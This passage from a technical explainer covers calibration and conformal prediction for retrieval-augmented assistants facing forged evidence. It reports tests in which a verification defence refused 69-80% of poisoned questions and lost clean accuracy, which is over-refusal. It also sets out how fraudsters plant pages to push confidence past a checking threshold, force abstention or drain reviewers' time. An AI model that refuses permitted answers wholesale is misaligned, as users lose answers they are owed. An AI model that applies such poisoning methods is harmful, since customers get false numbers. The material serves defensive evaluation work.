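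The training transferred only partly to new material. A model trained on one set of medical cases ranked the states in the other set better than an untrained model did, but its confidence stayed at the level that suited its training set. In one of the two transfer directions, this made its Brier score worse than the untrained model's, 0.167 against 0.124. Builders who move such a system to a new subject should therefore refit the final correction on data from that subject.

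Li, Shung and Stadie tested missing evidence and irrelevant paragraphs, but not forged evidence. A forged page that supplies the last missing fact could look just like the real decisive paragraph, and the model's confidence might then rise when it should fall. Builders could include forged evidence in training, since the target is how often the answer is right, but the model might learn to recognise only the forgeries it has seen.

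### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the builder wants 90% and has 99 past questions with known answers. For each question, the builder scores the right answer as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave it, then takes the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the assistant keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.15. If it gave three telephone numbers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, it would keep the first two, and the customer would see that the matter is unsettled.

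The guarantee holds even if the probabilities aren't calibrated. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the new question could equally well have come anywhere in the sequence of past ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it falls within the first 90 with probability 0.9.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. If 5% of questions involve forged evidence, a system can reach 90% coverage by covering 94.7% of the questions without forged evidence and none of the questions with it. If forgeries become more common after the builder sets the cutoff, exchangeability fails and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

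*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) applies the idea to evidence instead of answers. Their method returns one set of passages that support a claim and another set that refute it. Each set should contain at least one valid passage with the chosen probability, provided that the search found one. On claims like those they used to set the cutoffs, coverage was within 5.4 percentage points of the target. On a different collection, it fell as much as 12.7 points short. They stress that including a passage in a set doesn't mean the passage is true. The supporting set can contain a forged page alongside a genuine one and still meet the guarantee.

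An adversary can also attack the cutoff directly. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that tiny changes to an input, such as an image, can sharply reduce coverage. Robust versions calculate the most that any permitted change could have shifted a score, then keep every candidate that might have passed without the change. This makes the sets larger and usually takes a lot of computing. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computing by using a single randomly altered copy of each input.

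Other researchers keep the ordinary prediction sets and measure how attacks affect coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far coverage can fall for every attack size. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) set the cutoff on attacked examples and found that coverage then stays close to the target over a range of attack strengths. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), some robust methods address poisoning as well as altered inputs.

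Such guarantees hold only for changes up to a stated size, and a fraudster's new web page need not resemble an honest one. Assuming a limit on the number of dishonest sources fits that problem better. Dubey, Guha and Huo (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*, consider a group of sources, such as hospitals with separate records, that each score every candidate answer. Up to a declared number of these sources may report any scores, both on the past questions used to set the cutoff and on the new question.

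The method relies on the same sources being honest when the cutoff is set and when the new question is scored. With 16 sources and at most two dishonest ones, there are 137 possible groups of honest sources. The method keeps a candidate only if at least one of these groups supports it, using that group's scores for both the cutoff and the new question.

Suppose the question is which material conducts electricity, and lower scores mean more plausible answers. On past questions, 14 honest sources scored the right answer at 0 and two dishonest ones scored it at 0.8. The honest sources now score copper at 0 and wood at 0.1, while the dishonest ones score everything at 0.9. A simpler rule compares the lowest average score for wood in one group, 0.1, with the loosest cutoff from another, 0.114, so it keeps wood as a possible answer. But in every group, wood's average score is 0.1 above that group's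 cutoff, so Dubey and colleagues' method drops it.

In the tests, the answer sets reached the target as long as the number of misbehaving sources didn't exceed the declared number, while plain averaging could miss it. Raising the declared number from two to six in simulations added only about 0.2 answers to the average set, compared with about one for a simpler robust method.

The guarantee doesn't cover forged identities, poisoned documents in an honest source's collection, or changes in the kind of question asked. So it suits a fixed panel of known databases better than an open web search, where one fraudster's page could mislead most of the panel at once.

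### Testing each kind of evidence separately

A builder can test for these failures by preparing each question with clean, copied, conflicting and forged evidence, then scoring each condition separately. All versions of a question should go in the same set, either the one used to fit the calibration correction or the one used to test it, so that the system isn't tested on questions whose answers it has already seen.

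Suppose the support-line assistant handles 10,000 questions, at the usual cost of $990 for a false number and $10 for a withheld genuine one.

| Evidence | Questions | Stated confidence | Genuine (%) | Brier score | Calibration error | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8,000 | 0.995 | 99.9 | 0.001 | 0.004 | $0.99 |
| Copied | 1,500 | 0.995 | 98.0 | 0.020 | 0.015 | $19.80 |
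| Conflicting | 450 | 0.60 | 60.0 | 0.240 | 0 | $6.00 |
| Forged | 50 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.995 | $990.00 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.977 on average | 97.3 | 0.020 | 0.004 | $8.98 |

The bottom row shows a calibration error of only 0.004. Never giving out a number would cost $9.73 per question, more than the assistant does. But the assistant is wrong about every forged number, and these 50 questions account for 55% of the total cost. With copied evidence, giving out the numbers also cost more than withholding them, which would have cost $9.80 each. With conflicting evidence, the assistant is perfectly calibrated and rightly withholds the numbers, even though its Brier score is much worse than with clean or copied evidence.

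If another 50 clean questions became forged ones, the cost would rise to $13.93 per question, and the customer would be better off without the assistant. The assistant breaks even when 0.58% of questions are forged. Nobody knows next year's share, so this threshold is more useful to a builder than the average cost.

As a control for the forged condition, the test should also include genuine numbers that have just appeared on equally unfamiliar pages. Otherwise, an assistant could score perfectly on the forged numbers by distrusting every new page.

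### When to abstain, and who benefits

Suppose a person can check any number for $3 and is always right. Checking is then cheaper than withholding the number if the confidence is above 0.30, and cheaper than giving it out if the confidence is below 0.997. In the test above, the assistant would send every number to the person, and the cost per question would fall from $8.98 to $3.00.

This works only while the assistant's confidence in forged numbers stays below 0.997. A fraudster who adds enough pages to push it to 0.999 avoids the check. For high-stakes answers, the builder can require a check whenever one person could have written all the evidence, however high the confidence is.

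Abstention can also make a defence look better than it is. In He's tests, one defence withheld an answer unless a second model could confirm every sentence from the cited evidence. Setups with this layer refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. When He combined it with two other defences, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 20% of the poisoned questions and got 16.7% of them right. A filter that admitted only passages from approved documents let 2.3% of attacks succeed, while the system answered every question and got 85.7% right. For this reason, He recommends reporting the refusal rate and clean accuracy beside every attack success rate.

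An adversary may want the assistant to abstain. A fraudster who can't make it accept a false number can create enough conflict to stop it from giving out the genuine one, and the customer may then find the fraudster's number elsewhere. Suppose two pages that the fraudster can't alter list the genuine number, which gives odds of 2,256 to 1 in its favor. The fraudster adds two pages that list a different number. If the assistant treats the new pages as honest, each cuts the odds by a factor of about 20, the confidence falls to 0.85, and the assistant withholds the genuine number.

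The limit on how much a forgeable page can count also applies to pages that lower the confidence. If there is a 0.1 probability that one adversary controls both new pages, the two together can't cut the odds by more than a factor of 10. The confidence stays above 0.995, and the assistant still gives out the number. The drawback is that an honest warning on those pages would count for just as little.

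In Jenkins and Cardei's method, the effect of a forged passage depends on the abstention rule. When the method finds evidence on both sides, it compares the strongest supporting passage with the strongest refuting one and abstains if the difference is no larger than a set margin. If the margin is wide, one forged passage can make the system abstain. Jenkins and Cardei set the margin to zero, so a forgery can reverse the verdict if it is even slightly stronger than the best genuine passage on the other side.

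If every conflict goes to a person, an attacker can use up that person's time by planting fake pages, because each check costs $3 and a fake page may cost almost nothing. The builder can limit this by reusing each check's result for every later question about the same number. A sudden rise in conflicts about one manufacturer is a reason to look for planted pages.
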